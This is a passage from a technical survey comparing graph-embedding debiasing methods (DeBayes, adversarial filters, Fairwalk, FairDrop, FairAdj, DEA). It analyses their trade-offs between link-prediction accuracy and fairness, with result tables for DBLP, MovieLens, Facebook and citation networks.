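DeBayes has no setting for the strength of debiasing. In the code that Buyl and De Bie released, the user chooses only a prior for training and another for prediction. The method therefore produces a single combination of bias and accuracy. It can handle several sensitive attributes at once, but if the constraints describe the network almost completely, little useful information remains for the embedding.

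The oblivious prior can also be biased. If one group has more links per person, a person's link count is partial evidence of their group. Buyl and De Bie suggest basing the prior only on the network's overall density in such cases.

### Adversarial filters

The first of the two rival methods in the experiment comes from Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*. They imagine a button that tells a film site to ignore the user's gender. Other users might want the site to ignore their age, or both. Each sensitive attribute $k$ therefore has its own filter $f_k$, a small neural network that turns a node's vector into one without that attribute. For a chosen set $S$ of attributes, the system averages the filtered vectors:

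$$z_{u,S}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S} f_k(z_u).$$

Training is adversarial, similar to the method Liao and colleagues later used. One adversary per attribute tries to predict that attribute's value from $z_{u,S}$, and $\lambda$ again sets the weight given to defeating the adversaries. Each round uses a random selection of attributes so that the filters learn to work in combination.

An embedding can defeat the adversary without being useful. Bose and Hamilton note that at very high $\lambda$ the model could give everyone the same vector. *Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations* (2021) makes the same objection, using random vectors as the example.

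In Bose and Hamilton's own test on MovieLens-1M, filtering for gender, age and occupation together reduced the AUC for predicting gender from 0.712 to 0.511. The error in the predicted ratings rose 17%, from 0.865 to 1.01, which is more than the "roughly 10%" in their summary of the MovieLens and Reddit results.

They also tested the adversarial method on Freebase, a network of facts about people, places and works, where the "sensitive" attributes were types of entity, such as award nominee. The method reduced the AUC for these attributes from 0.97–0.99 to about 0.8, but the average rank of the correct answer worsened from 285 to 542. An entity's type largely determines which links it can have, much as a paper's topic influences its citations, so the attribute is hard to remove without harming predictions.

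### Fairwalk

The second competing method, *Fairwalk* (Rahman, Surma and colleagues, 2019), changes the random walks in node2vec. Each step first picks one of the sensitive groups present among the neighbours, with equal probability, and then a neighbour from that group, instead of choosing among all neighbours with equal probability. The rest of the training stays the same.

In the ten-person network, Cleo has three northern friends and one southern friend, Gia. From Cleo, a plain walk moves to Gia a quarter of the time, and Fairwalk moves to her half of the time. Over a long walk, Fairwalk raises the share of steps between regions from 20% to about 37%. But Ben, Dan, Hugo and Ida have friends only in their own region, so Fairwalk doesn't change the probabilities of the steps that leave them.

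Rahman and colleagues tested friend recommendations on Instagram networks from Los Angeles and London, using software to infer gender and race from profile pictures. Fairwalk reduced the variance in recommendation rates between types of pair by 61% to 91%. Its precision and recall for hidden friendships were always lower than node2vec's, especially when race was the sensitive attribute. They attribute the loss to moving away from the network's biased growth. The same argument about biased records complicates the interpretation of any loss of accuracy in a social network. Later studies tested Fairwalk on other networks and in node classification.

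### The design of the experiment

Buyl and De Bie compared the three methods on two networks. The first is the DBLP network described earlier, with continent as the sensitive attribute. The second is MovieLens-100k, which has 2,625 nodes, each a user or a film, and 100,000 links between users and the films they rated. Its sensitive attributes are the users' gender, age (in seven brackets) and occupation (in 21 categories). Buyl and De Bie ignored the number of stars in each rating.

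They ran each method ten times, hiding a different random 20% of the links for testing each time. They tuned the main settings for link AUC. They also ran each method without debiasing, which meant ordinary CNE for DeBayes, $\lambda=0$ for the filters, and plain node2vec for Fairwalk.

To measure representation bias, they trained two downstream classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM) with a non-linear kernel, on 80% of the nodes and tested them on the rest. The SVM classifies a node by its closeness to individual training nodes, so unlike logistic regression, it can recognise groups that occupy several separate areas of the embedding space.

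### Results on DBLP and MovieLens

On DBLP, DeBayes lost little link AUC and made logistic regression worse at recovering the continent, but the SVM could still separate the continents clearly. A researcher who had used only logistic regression would have concluded that DeBayes removed much more information about the continent than it did.

The sparsity of the network probably explains the difference between the two classifiers. If a European author has three co-authors among 1,000 Europeans, the biased prior gives her links to those 1,000 an average probability of only 0.3%. To predict her actual co-authors, the embedding must still place those three close to her. Research groups therefore form tight clusters, and most members of a cluster work on the same continent. The clusters of one continent may be scattered across the embedding, in which case logistic regression cannot separate the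 continents well. An SVM can still infer an author's continent from those of her nearest neighbours.

The adversarial filters made the continent hard to recover even with the SVM, but link AUC fell sharply. Buyl and De Bie stopped at $\lambda=100$ because predictions were already much worse than with the other methods. They suspect that the adversarial term makes training unstable, which agrees with what Liao and colleagues later reported for their own method.

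Fairwalk had no significant effect on DBLP. Buyl and De Bie suggest that many authors have co-authors from only one continent, in which case Fairwalk takes the same steps as node2vec. This is plausible because authors have 3.5 co-authors on average, and only about 2.8 after the test links are removed. Any author left with a single co-author necessarily has neighbours from only one continent.

On MovieLens, DeBayes reduced both classifiers to near-random predictions of gender, age and occupation, again with a limited loss of AUC. The filters also brought gender prediction close to chance. Neither method made the predicted links nearly as fair as those of a random predictor, although the gaps were small to begin with. Fairwalk slightly reduced link AUC and made gender easier to recover. This may be because it visits members of the smaller gender group more often, so their vectors get more training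 than those of other users.

In link prediction on DBLP, untreated CNE already had smaller parity and equal opportunity gaps than the two competing methods, and DeBayes reduced them further. So DeBayes can make link predictions fairer even when a stronger classifier can still infer the sensitive attribute from the embeddings.

### A second test with exact figures

The DBLP paper shows its results as plots. *The KL-Divergence between a Graph Model and its Fair I-Projection* (Buyl and De Bie, 2021), which presents another debiasing method, has tables for a second set of experiments. These cover political blogs, MovieLens-100k and Facebook, again with ten runs each, and measure representation bias as the AUC of logistic regression.

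| Network and attribute | Method | Link AUC, before → after | Representation bias, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs, party | DeBayes | 0.962 → 0.937 | 0.979 → 0.699 |
| Political blogs, party | Filters, $\lambda=100$ | 0.938 → 0.789 | 0.977 → 0.859 |
| Political blogs, party | Filters, $\lambda=1000$ | 0.938 → 0.544 | 0.977 → 0.595 |
| MovieLens-100k, age | DeBayes | 0.906 → 0.921 | 0.547 → 0.524 |
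| MovieLens-100k, age | Filters, $\lambda=1000$ | 0.916 → 0.772 | 0.631 → 0.547 |
| Facebook, gender | DeBayes | 0.982 → 0.981 | 0.601 → 0.592 |
| Facebook, gender | Filters, $\lambda=1000$ | 0.981 → 0.904 | 0.601 → 0.586 |

On the political blogs, DeBayes removed a large part of the information about party and lowered link AUC by 0.025. The filters removed more only at $\lambda=1000$, where link prediction was barely better than chance. On Facebook, DeBayes barely lowered link AUC but also removed almost no information about the sensitive attribute. The filters lowered AUC there by 0.077 and reduced representation bias by only 0.015, which is smaller than the variation between runs.

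DeBayes made link predictions fairer than CNE on the political blogs, but not on MovieLens or Facebook. On the blogs, the parity gap fell from 0.077 to 0.012 and the equal opportunity gap from 0.226 to 0.065. These figures from the paper contradict the claim in its text that DeBayes did not make link predictions fairer than CNE.

### How much accuracy comes from the prior

Comparing total AUC makes DeBayes look better than it is, because part of its accuracy doesn't depend on the embedding. The 2021 experiments also include a model that predicts links from the oblivious prior alone, using only link counts.

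| Network | Prior alone | CNE | DeBayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs | 0.927 | 0.962 | 0.937 |
| MovieLens-100k | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.921 |
| Facebook | 0.845 | 0.982 | 0.981 |

On the political blogs, the untreated embedding adds 0.035 to the AUC of the prior, and the debiased embedding adds only 0.010. By this measure, debiasing removed about 70% of the embedding's contribution. Someone who used the vectors without the prior, for example to train another classifier, might therefore lose much more accuracy than the 0.025 drop in AUC suggests. The filters have no such prior, which may explain part of their much larger loss.

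Link counts are probably less useful on DBLP. In a larger co-authorship network of astrophysicists, Kang and colleagues found that adding them to the prior raised CNE's AUC only from 0.987 to 0.988. If DBLP is similar, most of the accuracy comes from the embedding, and the small loss in accuracy means DeBayes preserved most of the useful information. But it also preserved enough information for an SVM to identify an author's continent. The DBLP result therefore measures the accuracy lost by hiding continent from logistic regression, and hiding it from a stronger classifier could reduce accuracy much more.

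### Is the trade-off inevitable?

Buyl and De Bie conclude that there is "inevitably a trade-off between fairness and prediction AUC". On DBLP, both methods that reduced bias lost AUC. But on MovieLens, Fairwalk worsened both AUC and representation bias, which is not a trade-off.

The 2021 experiments contain a clearer exception. In that work, Buyl and De Bie introduce a training penalty on the distance between the model's predictions and the nearest predictions that meet a chosen fairness criterion. When they applied it to CNE on MovieLens with demographic parity as the criterion, the parity gap fell from 0.046 to 0.013 and AUC rose from 0.906 to 0.915. The equal opportunity gap also fell, from 0.119 to 0.081, but age became somewhat easier to recover from the embeddings. Buyl and De Bie did little tuning, so a better-tuned CNE might have matched or exceeded the debiased model's AUC.

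On the political blogs, where most links join blogs with the same leaning, the same penalty brought the parity gap to 0.010 but lowered AUC from 0.962 to 0.882. DeBayes reached almost the same gap, 0.012, with an AUC of 0.937, so most of the AUC lost with the penalty was avoidable on this network.

The lower bounds in the previous section do not show that the trade-off is inevitable either, because they do not cover AUC or gaps in average scores, the measures used here. The experiments by Buyl and De Bie support the narrower claim that debiasing tends to lower AUC when the sensitive attribute strongly influences the links, as political party does among the blogs, and that the size of the loss depends heavily on the method.

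## FairDrop on citation, social and collaboration networks

Buyl and De Bie measured accuracy losses on networks of co-authorship, film ratings, blogs and friendships, but not on citation networks. Spinelli and colleagues compared DeBayes, Fairwalk and their own method, FairDrop, on one social network (Facebook), one collaboration network (DBLP) and three citation networks (Cora, Citeseer and PubMed). They used the same classifiers and measures on all five, which allows a rough comparison between types of network.

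### How FairDrop removes edges

For every epoch (one pass through the training data), FairDrop makes a new random copy of the network with fewer edges. Each copy takes three steps:

1. FairDrop assigns a 1 to every pair of nodes from different groups and a 0 to every pair from the same group. This grid of ones and zeros is the homophily mask.
2. It leaves each entry unchanged with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$ and flips it with probability $\tfrac12-\delta$. The user chooses $\delta$ between 0 and ½.
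3. It keeps an edge for this epoch only if the edge's entry is now 1.

The second step, randomised response, comes from survey research. A respondent facing an embarrassing question secretly tosses a coin, answers honestly on heads, and on tails lets a second toss decide the answer. The answer is then true three times out of four, which corresponds to $\delta=0.25$, the value Spinelli and colleagues used in their main experiments.

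An edge between groups therefore survives with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$ and an edge within a group with probability $\tfrac12-\delta$. At $\delta=0$, FairDrop removes half of all edges at random. This is plain edge dropout, which GNN researchers use to prevent overfitting. At $\delta=\tfrac12$, FairDrop removes every edge within a group and keeps every edge between groups.

The ten-person network has 12 friendships within regions and 3 between them. At $\delta=0.25$, FairDrop keeps an average of 3 friendships within regions and 2.25 between them in each epoch. This lowers attribute homophily from 0.80 to about 0.57, but it also removes 65% of the network's edges. Ben, whose three friends are all northerners like him, has no friends left in 42% of epochs ($0.75^3$). Ana, who has two northern friends and one southern friend, loses all three in only 14% of epochs. No friendship is removed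 permanently, though, and each one within a region appears in about 50 of 200 epochs.

In general, FairDrop changes a homophily of $h$ to approximately

$$h'=\frac{(\tfrac12-\delta)\,h}{(\tfrac12-\delta)\,h+(\tfrac12+\delta)(1-h)}.$$

The next table applies this formula at $\delta=0.25$ to edge counts from Li and colleagues. Their versions of the networks differ somewhat from those in the FairDrop experiments, and their Facebook data cover only one user's circle of 786 people.

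| Network and attribute | Homophily by chance | Before | After | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people, region | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 35% |
| Facebook, gender | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 47% |
| PubMed, topic | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 37% |
| Cora, topic | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 35% |

The same $\delta$ has very different effects on Cora and Facebook. After FairDrop, Cora papers still cite their own topic more than three times as often as they would by chance. On Facebook, homophily was already close to chance, and FairDrop pushes it far below, so most of the remaining friendships join people of different genders. In a network with two equal groups, $\delta=0.25$ brings homophily to the chance level only if it was 0.75 before.

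### Link accuracy with logistic regression

Spinelli and colleagues produced embeddings by combining FairDrop with node2vec, drawing a new copy of the network for each batch of random walks. FairDrop and Fairwalk used the same node2vec settings, and DeBayes used the settings in its published code. They ran each experiment ten times, with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing.

The table gives results for logistic regression only; some of the rankings change with a neural network or a random forest. Each cell shows link prediction accuracy, followed in brackets by representation bias, measured as balanced accuracy. Both are percentages.

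| Network and attribute | Bias by chance | Fairwalk | FairDrop | DeBayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, gender | 50 | 97.4 (53.1) | 96.0 (51.3) | 96.7 (52.0) |
| DBLP, continent | 20 | 92.9 (53.5) | 88.4 (31.6) | 87.2 (20.0) |
| Cora, topic | 14 | 83.0 (67.1) | 78.0 (56.0) | 72.8 (21.7) |
| Citeseer, topic | 17 | 79.7 (49.1) | 75.8 (39.4) | 70.0 (24.8) |
| PubMed, topic | 33 | 82.1 (68.1) | 79.8 (56.2) | 80.3 (49.3) |

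At first sight, debiasing lowers accuracy slightly in a social network and much more in citation networks. FairDrop is less accurate than Fairwalk by 1.4 percentage points on Facebook, 4.5 on DBLP and 5.0 on Cora. For DeBayes, the differences are 0.7, 5.7 and 10.2 points.

However, these differences only approximate accuracy costs, because the tables contain no untreated node2vec and the baseline is instead Fairwalk, the mildest of the three methods. Fairwalk is probably a reasonable substitute on DBLP, where Buyl and De Bie found that it had no significant effect. Li and colleagues also found almost no difference between Fairwalk and node2vec on the UNC28 friendship network, with an AUC of 0.872 for both. But neither DBLP nor UNC28 is a citation network, and Fairwalk might have more effect on citations. If Fairwalk loses accuracy on Cora, as it did on Instagram, the true accuracy cost of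 FairDrop there is more than 5.0 points.

DeBayes is even harder to judge because it builds on conditional network embedding rather than node2vec, so the gap between it and Fairwalk includes any difference between the two embedding methods. The classifiers also appear to have used only the final embeddings, without the prior that DeBayes normally adds when it predicts links. That could explain part of its large deficit on Cora and Citeseer.

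Although PubMed is a citation network, FairDrop trails Fairwalk there by only 2.3 points and DeBayes by 1.8. These gaps are closer to those on Facebook than to those on Cora.

The ranking also depends on whether losses are measured in percentage points or as relative increases in error. By the relative measure, the loss is larger on Facebook than on any of the citation networks. Fairwalk gets only 2.6% of test pairs wrong on Facebook, which leaves little room for a large difference in percentage points, but FairDrop raises the error to 4.0%, an increase of more than half. On Cora the error rises from 17.0% to 22.0%, an increase of less than a third, and on PubMed it rises by only 13%.

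Compared with Fairwalk, FairDrop lowered representation bias, which measures how much information about the attribute the embeddings retain, by 21.9 points on DBLP and 11.1 on Cora, but by only 1.8 on Facebook. For each point of bias removed, it lost 0.2 points of accuracy on DBLP, 0.5 on Cora and 0.8 on Facebook. The Facebook figure is very imprecise, because the reduction in bias there is not much larger than the variation between runs.

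Testing single vectors also understates what an outsider could learn. Spinelli and colleagues used the vectors of both ends of an edge to predict both groups. After FairDrop, logistic regression scored 73.8% on Cora this way, up from 56.0% with single vectors. This is expected because two linked papers usually share a topic. On Facebook the score rose from 51.3% to 62.3%, although friendships there hardly depend on gender. This may be because people with many friends appear in both the training and the test edges, so the classifier can learn to recognise them individually.

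FairDrop has a clear advantage in speed. On DBLP it took 50 seconds, compared with about 280 for Fairwalk and 33 minutes for DeBayes.

### Network type or sensitive attribute?

Each network in these experiments has only one sensitive attribute: gender for Facebook, continent for DBLP and topic for the citation networks. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of the network type from the effect of the attribute, and the attributes differ greatly. With Fairwalk's embeddings, logistic regression predicts gender on Facebook with a balanced accuracy of 53.1%, where guessing gives 50%. A debiasing method has almost no gender information to remove, so it can leave the embeddings nearly unchanged. Topic, by contrast, is a major reason why papers cite each other.

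Other data show that, within one type of network, some attributes divide people more strongly than others. Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, measured the assortative mixing coefficient, which is 0 when groups mix at random. For gender it was 0.06 in a Facebook friendship network and 0.10 in a co-authorship network from the research archive HAL, so gender divides both only weakly. Continent divides the co-authorship network DBLP more strongly, as the results for untreated models below show, and region strongly divides the social network Pokec.

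Marey and colleagues also generated artificial networks resembling three real ones (political blogs, Facebook friendships and the HAL co-authorships), with 1,024 versions of each that varied in homophily and group sizes. They then used network structure to predict how unfair the links suggested by untreated models would be. The assortative mixing coefficient alone explained 81% to 97% of what all their structural measures explained together. This supports the view that homophily matters more than the label "social" or "collaboration". But other properties, such as how mixed each person's circle of friends is, still mattered at a fixed level of homophily. These results concern the unfairness of predictions, not how much accuracy is lost by debiasing.

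The number of groups also differs, from two on Facebook to seven on Cora. The earlier formula for the lowest possible error under exact parity depends on both homophily and the number of groups. It gives about 1% for gender on Facebook, 18% for topic on PubMed and 31% for topic on Cora. FairDrop's deficits of 1.4, 2.3 and 5.0 points increase in the same order, as do DeBayes's. However, three networks are too few to establish a pattern, and the formula applies to parity in predictions, while the table shows what can be inferred from the embeddings.

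Density may also explain part of why Cora lost more accuracy than Facebook. With the test edges removed and FairDrop applied at $\delta=0.25$, a Facebook user still has about 16 of 44 friends in an average epoch, while a paper in Cora has only 1.6 of 5.7 links. Density cannot be the whole explanation, because PubMed is sparser than Cora and lost less accuracy.

A cleaner test would keep the network fixed and change the attribute, for example by debiasing DBLP once for continent and once for gender.

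### Graph neural networks on the citation networks

Spinelli and colleagues also tested FairDrop with GNNs that learn the embedding and predict links in one step. These experiments do include untreated models. The table shows the results for GCN, a standard design that weights neighbours by how many links they have. The first figure is accuracy in per cent. The second is the dyadic parity gap in percentage points, so 53.5 corresponds to 0.535 on the scale used earlier.

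| Training | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 81.0 / 53.5 | 76.7 / 42.6 | 88.0 / 43.9 |
| Plain edge dropout | 82.4 / 56.4 | 78.9 / 44.9 | 88.0 / 43.7 |
| FairDrop | 82.4 / 52.9 | 79.2 / 42.6 | 88.4 / 42.5 |

FairDrop increases accuracy on all three networks. On Cora, accuracy rises by 1.4 points to 82.4%. Plain edge dropout, which ignores topic, reaches the same accuracy, so the gain comes from removing edges at random and not from FairDrop's preference for edges between groups. Random removal prevents the GNN from relying too much on particular citations. Plain dropout is therefore the appropriate baseline, and compared with it, FairDrop's preference does not change accuracy on Cora and reduces the parity gap by 3.5 points.

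Compared with the untreated model, the gap falls only from 53.5 to 52.9 on Cora and does not change on Citeseer. The debiasing does not reduce accuracy, but that is less impressive given that it removes almost no bias.

FairDrop had more effect with GAT, a model that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. On Cora the gap fell from 54.9 to 48.9 and accuracy from 80.2% to 79.2%. On PubMed the gap fell from 42.3 to 37.4 and accuracy from 80.8% to 79.0%. On Citeseer the gap rose slightly, from 42.4 to 42.9, and accuracy also rose. In Spinelli and colleagues' tables, FairDrop did not improve every fairness measure for every model, although they write that it improved the fairness measures on every dataset.

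FairDrop barely improved the finer measures on Cora. When Spinelli and colleagues compared all 28 kinds of topic pair, the gap between the highest and lowest rates of predicted links rose from 88.3 points for the untreated GCN to 89.4 with FairDrop. They attribute this to Cora's seven topics and to the dominance of citations within a topic. Small samples probably contribute too. If 19% of the roughly 1,600 test citations cross topics, the 21 kinds of mixed pair average about 14 citations each, and a rate based on only a few citations can easily be 0% or 100%.

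### What happens as δ increases

In a separate experiment, Spinelli and colleagues varied $\delta$ for link prediction with a GNN on Citeseer. For values between about 0.2 and 0.3, AUC was at least as high as with plain dropout, and the parity gaps were smaller. Beyond a certain point, AUC dropped substantially.

They explain the drop by the loss of randomness. At $\delta=0.25$ the GNN trains on a different network in every epoch, but at $\delta=0.5$ the network is the same in every epoch, so the benefit of dropout disappears. In homophilous networks, the loss of edges is probably a second cause. FairDrop keeps a share $\tfrac12+\delta(1-2h)$ of the edges. At a homophily of $h=0.80$, this share falls from 50% to 20% as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 0.5, and many nodes lose all their neighbours. In the ten-person network, only the three friendships between regions would remain, and Ben, Dan, Hugo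 and Ida would have no friends in any epoch. The experiment changes both the mix and the number of edges, so it cannot show which of the two lowers AUC.

On Facebook, where Spinelli and colleagues used node2vec embeddings and a random forest, AUC instead kept rising as $\delta$ increased and representation bias fell. They call this surprising and suggest that links between groups are hard to predict when embeddings within a group are too similar. The network's density and weak homophily may also help. Its homophily is 0.57, so FairDrop keeps 43% of edges even at $\delta=0.5$, and most users still have many friends in the training data.

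Neither curve shows how much accuracy FairDrop loses compared with ordinary node2vec, because both begin at $\delta=0$, where FairDrop already removes half of the edges. The rise in AUC on Facebook therefore means only that biased dropout beat unbiased dropout, and it comes from a single split of the data.

### FairAdj

FairAdj, which Li and colleagues tested on UNC28, produced the largest reductions in the parity gap on citation networks. It keeps the list of edges but changes how much weight the GNN gives each neighbour when averaging their vectors. Training alternates between training the GNN to predict links with the neighbour weights fixed, and adjusting those weights with the GNN fixed to reduce the difference between the average scores of same-group and mixed pairs.

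The weights must satisfy two rules. Pairs without an edge keep a weight of zero, so FairAdj cannot add links. The weights from a node to itself and its neighbours cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If an adjustment breaks the second rule, FairAdj moves to the nearest set of weights that satisfies it. The number of adjustments in each round, $T_2$, controls the strength of debiasing. With more adjustments, the weights move further from the original network.

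A simplified version of Li and colleagues' analysis shows how this works and where it stops. Suppose there are two groups and every node starts with its group's mean vector. One round of averaging then multiplies the distance between the group means by

$$|1-b_0-b_1|,$$

where $b_0$ is the average weight that members of group 0 give to neighbours in group 1, and $b_1$ is the reverse. If all ten people in the example give equal weight to themselves and each friend, $b_0$ and $b_1$ are both 0.14, and 72% of the distance remains. To close it completely, FairAdj would have to raise both to 0.5. Only Ana, Cleo and Eva have southern friends, so each of them would need to give 83% of her weight to that one friend, and likewise for the three southerners with northern friends. Their new vectors would then describe someone else more than themselves, which makes it harder to predict their other friendships.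 If fewer than half of the people in each region had a friend in the other, no choice of weights could close the gap in one round.

Spinelli and colleagues ran FairAdj with $T_2=5$ and $T_2=20$. The table compares the stronger setting with the untreated GCN. FairAdj uses a different kind of GNN, a variational graph autoencoder, so the untreated GCN is not quite the right baseline.

| Network | Accuracy, before → after | Parity gap, before → after | Gap from coin tosses at the same accuracy |
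|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0 → 71.8 | 53.5 → 32.3 | 37.6 |
| Citeseer | 76.7 → 74.4 | 42.6 → 31.0 | 38.9 |
| PubMed | 88.0 → 73.8 | 43.9 → 28.9 | 27.5 |

Accuracy falls by 9.2, 2.3 and 14.2 points on the three citation networks. All three use topic as the attribute, so the loss varies widely even within one type of network. The order also differs from the logistic-regression results, where PubMed lost the least accuracy of the three.

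The last column is calculated, not measured. A predictor that tosses a coin for every pair has an accuracy of 50% and no parity gap. Replacing some of a model's predictions with coin tosses therefore shrinks its parity gap and its advantage over 50% accuracy by the same proportion. On Cora, FairAdj reduced that advantage from 31.0 to 21.8 points. Coin tosses that caused the same loss would have cut the parity gap to 37.6, so most of the reduction could be a side effect of worse predictions. On PubMed, coin tosses would have reduced the gap slightly more than FairAdj did. Citeseer is the only dataset where FairAdj clearly reduced the gap by more than its loss of accuracy would by itself.

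The gaps in equalised odds, which a perfect predictor would not have, support the same conclusion for PubMed. The gap was 13.2 before FairAdj and 14.0 after it, despite the large loss of accuracy. On Cora, the gap fell from 34.8 to 15.8, a larger drop than coin tosses would achieve.

FairAdj targets only the dyadic parity gap, the difference between same-group and mixed pairs. Oldenburg and colleagues confirmed that this measure can hide other disparities. On Cora, the gap fell while the largest difference between topics in the rate of predicted links rose from 13.6 to 23.0 points.

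The loss on UNC28 was much smaller. The untreated model's gap for gender was already small there, so FairAdj had little to correct.

### The same networks with an untreated baseline

*Drop Edges and Adapt* (Spinelli, Bianchini and Scardapane, 2023), which shares two authors with the FairDrop paper, later supplied the missing baselines for Facebook and DBLP. It reports results for GNNs trained with and without debiasing. The table again gives GCN's accuracy, followed by the dyadic parity gap.

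| Training | Facebook, gender | DBLP, continent |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 82.3 / 0.7 | 82.4 / 38.2 |
| Plain edge dropout | 77.9 / 0.9 | 75.6 / 30.1 |
| FairDrop | 77.4 / 0.6 | 74.0 / 27.7 |

These figures reverse the apparent ranking of network types. With a GNN, FairDrop lowered accuracy by 4.9 points on the social network and 8.4 on the collaboration network, but slightly improved it on the citation networks. On Facebook, the loss of accuracy did not improve fairness, because the untreated model's parity gap was already below one point.

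Most of the accuracy loss again comes from dropout itself. Plain dropout lowers accuracy by 4.4 points on Facebook and 6.8 on DBLP, and FairDrop's preference for edges between groups lowers it by only another 0.5 and 1.6 points. On DBLP, coin tosses that lowered accuracy to the same 74.0% would have reduced the parity gap to 28.3, almost the same as FairDrop's.

Node features probably explain why dropout helps on the citation networks but hurts on Facebook and DBLP. A GNN on Cora, Citeseer or PubMed also has the words of each paper's abstract, so it can still compare two papers after losing many of their citations. Facebook and DBLP have no node features. Spinelli, Bianchini and Scardapane instead used eigenvectors of each network's Laplacian matrix, which are computed from the edges, so the edges carry nearly all the information. They also used four layers for these two networks and two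 for the citation networks, which may have contributed to the difference.

FairAdj did even worse, with an accuracy of 57.9% on DBLP at $T_2=5$, not far above guessing. The parity gap fell to 11.0, but replacing enough predictions with coin tosses to reach the same accuracy would have lowered it to about 9. Spinelli, Bianchini and Scardapane report that FairAdj also failed on Facebook.

Their own method, DEA, shows that much of this loss is avoidable. DEA starts from a trained GNN. A small neural network then learns which edges to remove, about 10% of them, while the GNN adapts to the thinner network. Instead of removing edges at random, DEA chooses them with the help of a penalty on the link between a pair's type and its predicted score:

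$$\text{CovM}=\left|\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,v)\in E}(e_{uv}-\bar e)(\hat p_{uv}-t)\right|.$$

Here $e_{uv}$ is 1 if the two nodes belong to the same group and 0 otherwise, $\bar e$ is its average, $\hat p_{uv}$ is the predicted probability of a link, and $t$ is the cut-off for a positive prediction. The penalty is zero when same-group and mixed edges have the same average score, and it grows as the gap between the two averages widens, whichever is higher.

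On DBLP, DEA reduced the parity gap from 38.2 to 23.7 with an accuracy of 81.4%, one point below the untreated GCN. FairDrop's gap was larger and its accuracy 7.4 points lower. On Citeseer, DEA raised accuracy from 76.7% to 79.0% through extra training. When Spinelli, Bianchini and Scardapane trained the GCN for just as long without the penalty or edge removal, it reached 78.9% with a parity gap of 45.2. DEA's gap was 25.3, almost 20 points smaller, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

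This is compatible with the lower bound on error, which is much smaller when some of the gap remains. A second version of DEA, whose penalty compares each topic with all the others, had a parity gap of 34.4 on Cora. Given Li and colleagues' edge counts and a test set with equal numbers of edges and non-edges, any model with that gap must get at least 14% of pairs wrong. This version of DEA got 17.6% wrong. FairAdj had a similar gap of 32.3 and got 28.2% wrong, compared with a minimum of about 15%.

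DEA did not reduce the parity gap on every dataset. On PubMed the parity gap rose from 43.9 to 45.0, and accuracy rose by 0.9 points. On Facebook the parity gap rose from 0.7 to 1.6, though the equalised odds gap fell from 2.8 to 1.9.

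## How the choice of downstream classifier changes the result

The comparison of FairDrop with Fairwalk and DeBayes has so far used only logistic regression, both to predict links and to recover the sensitive attribute. Spinelli and colleagues also tested the same embeddings with a neural network and a random forest, and the choice of classifier changes which method performs best.

Logistic regression multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A three-layer neural network can combine the numbers in more complicated ways, so it can recognise a group that occupies several separate areas or surrounds another group. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single numbers, such as whether the seventh is above 0.3. Spinelli and colleagues tuned all three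 classifiers separately for each task and each set of embeddings.

### Recovering the sensitive attribute

The table shows representation bias for single nodes, measured as balanced accuracy in per cent. Each cell gives the score for logistic regression, then the neural network, then the random forest.

| Network and attribute | Chance | Fairwalk | FairDrop | DeBayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, gender | 50 | 53.1 / 58.9 / 53.5 | 51.3 / 49.9 / 50.0 | 52.0 / 58.9 / 53.4 |
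| DBLP, continent | 20 | 53.5 / 74.2 / 20.8 | 31.6 / 34.4 / 20.0 | 20.0 / 63.9 / 20.9 |
| Cora, topic | 14 | 67.1 / 71.9 / 35.2 | 56.0 / 58.5 / 19.4 | 21.7 / 66.7 / 25.8 |
| Citeseer, topic | 17 | 49.1 / 59.1 / 44.1 | 39.4 / 39.7 / 31.6 | 24.8 / 56.7 / 35.4 |
| PubMed, topic | 33 | 68.1 / 67.5 / 53.2 | 56.2 / 54.1 / 44.6 | 49.3 / 67.7 / 49.4 |

With logistic regression, DeBayes has the lowest bias on every network except Facebook, but with the neural network, FairDrop has the lowest bias on all five. FairDrop's scores differ by less than three points between the two classifiers, whereas DeBayes's rise by 18 to 45 points on every network except Facebook. On DBLP, DeBayes's score rises from 20.0%, which is exactly chance, to 63.9%. Buyl and De Bie likewise found that a non-linear SVM could still separate the continents.

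The random forest scores only 20.9% when predicting continent from DeBayes's DBLP embeddings. It does no better on Fairwalk's (20.8%), even though logistic regression scores 53.5% on those, so its low score on DeBayes's is not evidence that the continent information is gone. The information may be spread thinly over many of a vector's numbers, in which case trees that examine one number at a time would find little of it.

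The scores of exactly 20.0% should also be interpreted with care. The Facebook results are further evidence that the measure is balanced accuracy, even though its printed formula weights groups by size. The random forest scores 50.0% on FairDrop's embeddings in all ten runs. If groups were weighted by size, a classifier that assigned everyone to one gender would score that gender's share, which is 50.0% only if there are equal numbers of men and women. Spinelli and colleagues warn that a balanced measure may be unsuitable when some groups are very small.

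A classifier can assign everyone to the largest group even when the embeddings contain useful information. Suppose that 20% of authors work in Asia and the rest in Europe, and that the embeddings imply a 35% chance of Asia for half of the authors and a 5% chance for the other half. Europe is the better guess for every author, so a classifier that always picks the likelier continent has a balanced accuracy of 50%, the chance level. But ranking authors by their probability of working in Asia gives an AUC of 0.73. DeBayes's 20.0% on DBLP therefore shows that logistic regression always chose the same continent, but it may still have ranked authors better than chance.

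### Predicting links

The next table shows how many percentage points of link accuracy each method loses relative to Fairwalk, which again stands in for an untreated model. A negative number means the method was more accurate than Fairwalk.

| Network | FairDrop: logistic regression | FairDrop: neural network | FairDrop: forest | DeBayes: logistic regression | DeBayes: neural network | DeBayes: forest |
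|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| DBLP | 4.5 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 2.3 | −0.7 |
| Cora | 5.0 | 8.9 | 4.9 | 10.2 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Citeseer | 3.9 | 5.1 | 0.2 | 9.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
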